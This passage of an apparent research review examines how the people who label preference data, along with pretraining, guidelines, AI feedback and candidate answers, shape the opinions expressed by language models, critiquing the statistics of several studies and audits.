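The low p-values show that the differences recur across language models, but all seven models were trained on the same people's ratings. Other people from the same groups might produce different models. This risk is greatest for ethnicity, because the study had only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 emotional-awareness ratings in total. Because so few ratings could not cover all 1,761 answers, the Black and White raters also judged partly different answers.

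A useful control would be to divide the raters at random and train a model on each half. The two models would differ somewhat by chance. If repeated random splits often produced gaps of 0.04 or 0.05, the results for politics and ethnicity would be weak evidence of differences between the groups. Ali and colleagues do not report such a control.

The choice of judge also affects the result. To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, two human experts scored 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Random mistakes by the judge would mostly make differences between models harder to detect, but a consistent preference could create a false difference, for example if GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like liberal raters than conservative ones. Conservative raters might prefer the model trained on their own ratings, but the study did not have them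 compare the two models.

The paper treats lower toxicity as better, which is also a value judgement. Few people would defend the original answer that calls for a murderer to be tortured, but the study's definition of toxicity also includes rudeness and disrespect, and people reasonably disagree about when a blunt answer becomes rude. Ali and colleagues scored the trained models for toxicity and emotional awareness but not for helpfulness, so a model could improve its toxicity score by avoiding the question.

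The results may not extend to other subjects or to stronger models. All the ratings concerned gender-related prompts, and two of the seven starting models scored below 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%.

### How little a demographic group says about one person

Within each group, raters often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, far below the minimum of 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends. A model trained on "conservative feedback" therefore learns from ratings that often conflict.

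Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much demographics explain the variation between people who rated the same item. They used three datasets with many raters per item, including DICES. No single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

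A small gap in agreement can hide a larger difference between groups, however. Suppose that a share p₁ of one group and a share p₂ of another call an answer offensive. If we average agreement within the two groups and subtract agreement between them, the result is

(p₁ − p₂)²

If 40% of women and 35% of men call an answer toxic, two people of the same gender agree, on average, only 0.25 percentage points more often than a woman and a man do. A gap of 3.1 points could come from groups whose shares differ by about 18 points on every item. So a small gap in agreement or a low share of explained variation does not show that a group's average opinion matches everyone else's.

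Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when language models predicted the ratings. Models trained for the task without information about the annotator predicted individual ratings with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive labels) of 58.3%. Models that also received the annotator's demographic profile did no better, at 58.0% or 56.5% depending on the method. But the profiles did improve predictions of the average rating, reducing the squared error from 0.120 to 0.095 or 0.075.

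The researchers explain that averaging cancels individual quirks but not a shift shared by a whole group, just as it cancels annotators' independent mistakes but not a shared bias. But the profiles also improved the models' estimates of what people in general would think, which should not depend on who the annotator is. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than knowing how groups differ.

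Training on preferences similarly pools many people's labels. A characteristic that barely predicts one person's label can still change the model, especially where the pool is nearly evenly divided. But that characteristic is a poor basis for choosing individual annotators. A developer who hires ten conservatives to represent conservative opinion may get ten people whose average opinion is far from that of conservatives in general.

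### Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote

Ali and colleagues also tested ways of combining ratings when people disagreed about the same answer. They trained models on toxicity ratings from all participants and compared them with the untrained models. The label counts below are estimated from the dataset's size because the paper does not report how many preference pairs each method produced.

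| Method | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

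A simpler explanation is that keeping every rating provides more data. Training on one person's rating of each answer also avoids voting and keeps minority opinions in about their original proportions across the dataset. The main difference is that it uses a third as many labels. It did slightly worse than majority voting, so unaggregated ratings had no advantage when the number of labels was roughly equal. Most of the 53% therefore probably comes from the extra ratings.

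Averaging performed almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it left only one label per answer. Each average still draws on everyone's ratings, so it is less noisy than one person's rating. But averaging erases the disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. If recording the disagreement were what helped, averaging should have done much worse.

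Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this study because the scale had five points and most answers had only two or three raters. Two raters who choose different points always tie, and so do three who all choose different points. The researchers broke ties at random, so many of the "majority" labels were one rater's choice. This may be why voting did hardly better than choosing one rater. Voting between two options with more raters could give a different result.

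The same problem affects their test of rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. For the yes-or-no scale, the researchers discarded neutral ratings, so the models received fewer labels as well as less detailed ones. The researchers call the advantage of five points over three marginal, but they report a p-value of 0.0140 for it and 0.0141 for the clearer advantage of five points over two. These values are almost identical, so one of them may be a misprint.

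### Changing the mix of two groups' opinions

Ali and colleagues compared models trained on feedback from one group with models trained on feedback from another, but real annotator pools are mixtures. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture. They used OpinionQA, which contains US survey questions with answers broken down by demographic group, and kept only the questions on which two groups' most popular answers differed. This left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

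For each characteristic, they built 11 training sets in which the share of examples with one group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers. Some then went through DPO, others through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and others through both. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

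The researchers counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's most popular answer. On reworded training questions, the larger group's share of these matches was greater than its share of the training data, as the formula for mixed pools predicts when the penalty is weak. This happened with all three models and all three characteristics, and also when the researchers compared the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most likely one. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction but by less, and they changed little once a group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

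The training method mattered more than the choice of model or demographic characteristic. Amplification was strongest after supervised fine-tuning alone or when training ended with DPO, and weakest when training ended with GRPO. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in the training data.

Ali and colleagues also found that DPO had more effect than GRPO. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. They present this as an advantage because they wanted the models to change. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the smaller group lost more influence when the model responded more strongly to the data. Both results could reflect a tendency of DPO to push a model further in the direction of its training labels.

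Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse a preference that a model had already learned. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of examples from both groups brought the models back to equal agreement with each. DPO on an even mixture changed the models' preference little, and removing a strong preference required a clear majority of examples to come from the other group. If this holds for other annotators, a developer who trains on crowd labels first and later adds an equal number of expert labels may not give the two groups equal influence.

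The labels in this experiment were much cleaner than real preference data because each group's most popular answer stood for the whole group. A group that split 51 to 49 counted as unanimous. The experiment shows how training handles an existing imbalance, but not how often annotators from these groups would produce one.

### Training for one group and matching its members

Training a model on a group's opinions does not guarantee that it will represent the people in that group better. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models, before and after fine-tuning for German or Mexican culture, with demographic subgroups in survey data. German fine-tuning improved the match in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Mexican fine-tuning improved it in 40.8% and worsened it in 48.5%. The results were no better in the target countries, where each kind of fine-tuning improved the match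 in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success with survey data from Singapore. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, they asked models to predict the most common answer in a subgroup, such as people of a certain age, sex, ethnicity and religion. Fine-tuning on survey answers improved accuracy by an average of 17.4% on subgroups not in the training data. But on measures that count how far off a wrong answer is, it also widened the gap between the subgroups models predicted well and those they predicted badly. Models were already better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian people.

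An average improvement can therefore hide a loss for some of the people the training was meant to represent. Ali and colleagues could not have detected such a loss, because they used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models and did not compare the models' answers with the views of particular raters.

### A constitution written by the public

An earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), changed who wrote the rules instead of who judged the answers. It used Anthropic's training method of the time, which relied on a "constitution", a written list of principles. A language model judged which answers were more harmless by applying a principle from the list, so no human annotator labelled those pairs.

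The researchers asked 1,002 US adults how a chatbot should behave. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region but excluded people with no knowledge of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

The voting software sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the probability of agreement in the first group by the probability in the second, and chose the statements with the highest products. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement needed about 85% support in both groups, or at least 72% in one if the other was unanimous. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also excludes the questions on which the groups disagreed, so the public constitution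 cannot show how a model should handle disputes between participants.

Anthropic's own constitution drew on sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It and the public constitution shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

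The two models scored nearly the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's model scored 22 Elo points higher on a measure that is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table. That lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, but because the labels conflict, it is not entirely clear which model the raters considered safer.

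The models also handled some contentious questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

On OpinionQA, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and a chatbot that declines to take sides will not answer surveys as they do. Researchers who measure a model's values by its similarity to public opinion would count this as a failure, even though the model was following the public's instructions.

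The experiment shows that changing the rules can change some behaviour without changing general ability, but not what happens when different people judge the answers. It also included only one model of each kind, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

### The missing comparison of experts and crowds

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical models, one on labels from domain experts and the other on labels from crowd annotators, and then compared the values they express. Researchers have tested the central causal claim, that a model's values depend on who judges its answers, by varying annotators' demographic groups but not their expertise. Ali and colleagues ask how developers should balance signals from experts and users, but they trained none of their models on experts' ratings.

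Suitable data already exist in MultiPref, with its two expert and two crowd labels on each pair, but researchers who train on it have so far combined the two groups:

- Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among all four annotators as a sign of preference strength, which raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by three percentage points.
- *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses these estimates in DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, the win rate of a model based on Llama-3-8B rose from 36.7% to 41.1% after adjustment for answer length.
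- *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the share of votes for each answer instead of the majority's choice.

None of these methods shows whether experts and crowdworkers would produce different models. If both experts choose answer A and both crowdworkers choose B, the two-to-two vote looks the same as one in which each group is divided. Estimating annotators' reliability could even hide a real difference, because a method that gives more weight to people who agree with the rest may give less to experts who hold a minority view for good reasons.

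Researchers could test the effect of expertise directly by training one model on the two expert labels for each pair and another on the two crowd labels. Both models would learn from the same answers and the same number of labels, which would avoid two of the problems in the demographic study. As a control, researchers could train two more models, splitting each pair's four labels between them at random, two to each. If the expert and crowd models differed no more than the control models, the experts' graduate degrees would have had no detectable effect.

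The evaluation would need to separate knowledge from values. One set of prompts could have answers that specialists can check, such as the right dose of a drug. Another could have equally accurate answers that differ in priorities, such as whether to respect an elderly mother's wish to stay at home or press her to move. Since a single judge might share one group's standards, experts and crowdworkers should both judge the responses, without knowing which model wrote them. MultiPref's prompts are mostly general requests, so researchers might have to collect new labels on contested questions to detect a difference in values.

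## Audits of reward models and released models

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a company's model with different annotators, but they can ask the finished model survey questions and see which group of people gives the most similar answers. An audit like this can show that the model's answers match a group's. To attribute the match to the annotators, researchers also have to rule out the effects of the text the model was trained on, the company's instructions, feedback from other AI systems, and the limited set of answers the annotators could choose from.

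### Survey questions for language models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research surveys of US adults. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. Instead of asking for a written answer, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option's letter and rescaled these to add up to 1, leaving out refusals. They then compared the result with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

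match = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps probability must move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always chooses the next option, W is 1 and the match is 0.67. If it always chooses "not at all", the match is 0.

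All 60 groups matched the overall US population better than any of the models did. Most models matched it about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The newer feedback-trained models matched it less closely than the base models, which were trained only on text.

Part of this decline may come from the models' certainty rather than from different views. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four options. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while one that is certain of the most popular answer scores 0.67. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. Its answers were close to the most popular answers among liberals and moderates, but it did not reproduce the disagreement within those groups. Reward optimization with a weak penalty would concentrate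 probability in this way.

Comparing groups within one model is therefore safer than comparing overall scores. The table shows how much better each model matched liberals than conservatives, and people with incomes of at least $100,000 than those with incomes below $30,000.

| Model | Trained on human feedback | Liberal minus conservative | High income minus low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI) | No | −0.012 | −0.026 |
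| text-ada-001 | Yes | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | No | +0.001 | −0.024 |
| text-davinci-001 | Yes | +0.008 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | +0.019 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | +0.038 | +0.016 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | No | −0.014 | −0.031 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | +0.008 | −0.023 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift in OpenAI's feedback-trained models towards the views of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. In their table, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 match liberals better than conservatives and also match high earners better than low earners. The other feedback-trained models lean the same way relative to their base models, but text-ada-001 hardly moves on politics. The differences are also small, and the largest, 0.038, is about a ninth of a step on a four-point scale.

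The shift also varied by topic. On religion, even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best. The companies did not fully describe their models, so the base and feedback-trained versions may differ in ways other than the feedback training.

### InstructGPT's annotators

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's models favoured resembled the contractors who had labelled data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had sent these contractors an optional, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About three-quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Just over half identified as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, so each of these groups had three or four people.

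The respondents' education fits the shift well, because 89% of them had at least an undergraduate degree. But the match is with American graduates, and a graduate in Manila may hold different political views from one in Boston.

OpenAI's models matched the views of people over 65 poorly, but so did the base models, which no annotator had trained. The lack of older contractors therefore can't be the main reason for the poor match.

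The survey had no questions on politics, income or religion, so there is no confirmation that the contractors were liberal or high-income like the Americans whose views the models matched. Few freelance contractors in Bangladesh or the Philippines are likely to earn $100,000 a year. If anything, the contractors' nationalities suggest a mismatch on religion, because Bangladesh is mostly Muslim and OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched non-religious Americans better than Muslim ones. The contractors may differ from their compatriots, however.

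The labels used to train InstructGPT's reward model contained little direct evidence about opinions. Only 7.7% of the prompts asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. The model's answers to most political survey questions must have come from somewhere else, such as its pretraining or labels on other subjects.

OpenAI's earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a different pool of contractors, who came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American. Comparing the opinions of models trained by the two pools would not isolate the annotators' influence, because the projects also differed in their tasks and training data. Santurkar and colleagues warn that they cannot infer the make-up of the annotator pool from their results, since OpenAI has not disclosed who labelled the data for its commercial models.

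### Whose opinions reward models favour

Reward models show more directly what models learn from preference labels. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven open reward models, mostly with data collected in the third quarter of 2024. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to a survey question, then converted the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for two answers.

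On 493 questions from OpinionQA, the reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 were also among the closest matches. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the shift in OpenAI's models.

The seven models ranked the demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most similar for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) but much less similar for education (0.42), so the match with less educated people is one of the weaker patterns. Three of the seven models come from one developer, OpenAssistant, and may share training data.

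The conversion into probabilities could create a match by itself. If a reward model scores every option almost equally, its probabilities will also be almost equal, so it will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. Its match would be 1.00 for a group that splits equally over four options and 0.83 for the 40-30-20-10 group in the earlier example. If poorer or less educated respondents spread their answers more widely, the model would appear to favour them without favouring any opinion. The same effect could explain why base models match low-income people. A simple check would be to see which groups match an artificial model that always gives every option the same probability.

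Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a person from the target group in the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the description. The study did not compare the models with the people who labelled their training data.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may keep associations from that model's pretraining text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether these associations survive training on preference data.

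The researchers gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Psychologists call these two kinds of values agency and communion.

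Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Google's Gemma. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scored answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. One developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

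Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two models narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs suggested that about 100,000 are needed to remove most of the difference. Even with that many pairs, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

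The annotators cannot have caused these differences, because both models learned from the same labels. The controlled experiment started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions. That earlier training might have contributed to the differences, but the purely pretrained versions showed the same split.

The pretrained model can also influence the final chatbot in two ways. If a developer builds both the chatbot and the reward model from Llama, Llama's associations affect an answer's probability before RLHF and the score the reward model gives it.

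The evidence mainly concerns single words on two dimensions of value. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers showed the same pattern, but we cannot infer what a model would say about taxes or abortion from a preference for "freedom" over "love".

### What Anthropic's preference data reward

An audit can also isolate the effect of one dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAssistant reward models. The earlier one was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarisation, and the later one on the same three plus Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

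The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Anthropic wanted to reward two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers called the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, "spoiler features", meaning that a model might learn them by accident. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's score when the other features stayed the same.

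Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Its reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The preference for eloquence therefore predates training on Anthropic's data, which appear to have weakened it.

Positive tone had a separate effect on the reward model's choices. Revel and colleagues used another model to reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The share of pairs on which the reward model's choice matched the annotator's fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds of the reward model switching to the other answer rose by about 13%.

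At 74% agreement, the reward model still disagreed with the annotator on 26% of the pairs. The researchers call this "alignment resistance", but even a model that always matched the majority of annotators would disagree with the minority's labels.

GPT-4 Turbo's judgements give some idea of how AI feedback might differ from the crowd's. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the annotator on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also did, but on only 34% of those where neither did. Revel and colleagues suggest that the AI systems share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from people's. Alternatively, the annotators may have made more mistakes on the pairs where the AI systems disagreed with them.

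### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Annotators can influence a model only through the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied how much this limits what a company can learn about people's preferences. The researchers, most of them at Meta, recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

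Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations, with four answers to each. Three were chosen by hand to represent opposite sides of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. The fourth was Llama's ordinary answer, which the main analysis left out. It used two value dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones, and the other contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security, or "survival".

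Participants' average choices centred on the balanced position but varied widely in every country. The researchers then collected answers to the same requests from 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the values each answer expressed. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants scored within the range the models covered.

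The difference in average position is better established than the difference in variety. If the requests were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on one dimension is based on about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three hand-chosen answers would score between 0.2 and 0.8 about 95% of the time, so some of the variation between people may be noise. The models' averages are less noisy because the models answered every request, and random choices would not explain why those averages were so far to one side.

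### Preferences for answers that nobody wrote

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular answer. If a model writes four secular answers, a religious annotator can only pick the best of those. The label might record a preference for a warmer or shorter answer, but it can't record a preference for a religious one.

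This happened often with the usual method, in which a model writes each candidate independently with some randomness. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. If 40% of annotators always chose a traditional answer when they saw one, they would label 400 of every 1,000 comparisons but could choose a traditional answer in only 60 of them (0.15 × 400). In the other 340, they would have to choose another kind of answer.

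If traditional answers never appear in the comparisons, a larger or more diverse annotator pool would not help, because no label directly affects those answers' scores. The reward model has to estimate the scores from its pretraining and from comparisons of other answers. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably help either, because it changes the wording of answers more than the values they express.

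The researchers instead asked one model to write all four answers together, instructing it to produce responses "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

They then tried to train models towards each of the four values. Four common methods, including DPO, worked poorly when the candidate answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models. All four worked much better with negatively correlated candidates from a single model. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the five countries. For more than 2,500 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same answers,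 so researchers can also use the dataset to study disagreement.

### The Ghost Annotator

Demographic audits can also compare models with individual annotators. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation. Two small Llama models, two small Qwen models and human annotators rated comments for qualities such as offensiveness, violence and hate speech.

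The researchers calculated how unusual each annotator's labels were according to the model, then summarised each annotator's scores by their three quartiles. They summarised the model's scores in the same way, using only comments where its label matched none of the human labels. This summary is the "ghost annotator". They then found the quarter of annotators whose summaries were most similar to it. If demographic group made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall into that quarter.

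The researchers built the ghost annotator from three of the datasets and compared it with annotators from the fourth. Young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar to the models, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar. About 22% of the young men and 29% of the women were in the quarter of annotators closest to the models. These gaps are small. With 169 young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, the 22% has a margin of error of about six points, so it is compatible with the 25% expected if there were no difference.

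The results were almost identical for all four models, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign of shared bias in the pretraining text. But the method may have caused the similarity, because it reduces all of a model's judgements to three numbers. Different models can end up with nearly the same three numbers, and they will then rank the annotators in nearly the same order. The models differed much more when the ghost annotator and the human annotators came from the same dataset. The share of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa in the closest quarter then ranged from 13% to 27%, though the share of women from Oceania stayed above 28%.

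The researchers also argue that recruiting more diverse annotators is not enough, because young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the dataset and still resembled the models least. That conclusion does not follow, since these annotators did not train the four models and their number could not have affected how the models behaved.

### Rival explanations

Each possible cause of a model's opinions calls for an experiment that changes that cause and keeps the others the same.

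| Possible cause | What to change | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool | The people who label the same answers | Ali and colleagues, with demographic groups |
| Pretraining text | The pretrained model, with the same preference labels | Christian and colleagues, with reward models |
| Developer's guidelines | The instructions given to the same annotators | Huang and colleagues, with an AI judge instead of annotators |
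| AI-generated feedback | Whether people or an AI system label the same pairs | Revel and colleagues compared labels but trained no models on the AI's choices |
| Candidate answers | The answers offered to people with the same preferences | Zhang and colleagues at Meta |

Pretraining could plausibly explain what base models have in common, such as their better match with low-income people. It is a weaker explanation for a change after feedback, unless the company also switched base models. Meta's researchers found that the 21 models were less secular and self-expressive when prompted in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some leaned towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Differences in the text available in each language, or in the annotators who worked in it, could cause this.

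Guidelines could have contributed to the shift in OpenAI's models. The contractors' screening test measured their agreement with the researchers on sensitive texts, including political ones. For the final evaluations, OpenAI also instructed contractors to favour kindness and avoid biased language against particular groups. If the training instructions were similar, conservative and liberal contractors who followed them might have produced much the same labels. To test this, a developer could have one group of annotators label the same pairs under two sets of instructions and train a model on each set of labels. Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they gave an AI judge two constitutions, but it cannot show how people would have applied the rules.

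AI feedback needs a similar test, with one model trained on human labels and another on an AI system's labels for the same pairs. Revel and colleagues' results suggest that the labels would differ, but don't show how much the trained models would. The AI system's labels would also reflect opinions from its pretraining and from the people who trained it, so replacing annotators with AI feedback may pass on the preferences of an earlier pool of annotators.

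The evidence on candidate answers is more direct. Changing these answers changed which values the models could learn, even though the target values stayed the same. A narrow set of answers can therefore hide annotators' preferences, but this evidence doesn't show how much that contributed to the opinions of any particular released model.

Several causes can also work together, so evidence for one does not rule out the others. To compare their effects, researchers could train each of two pretrained models on labels from each of two annotator pools. Ali and colleagues used this kind of design when they trained seven language models on each group's ratings. Their results could show whether emotional awareness and toxicity depend more on the starting model or on the raters.

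None of these audits surveyed the opinions of the annotators who had trained the model. A developer could give its annotators a sample of the Pew questions and compare their answers with the model's before and after training. If the annotators shape the model's opinions, its answers should move towards theirs more than towards those of other people of the same age, education and nationality. If its answers move equally towards both, the annotators' individual opinions probably matter less than something they share with their demographic group, or than one of the rival causes.
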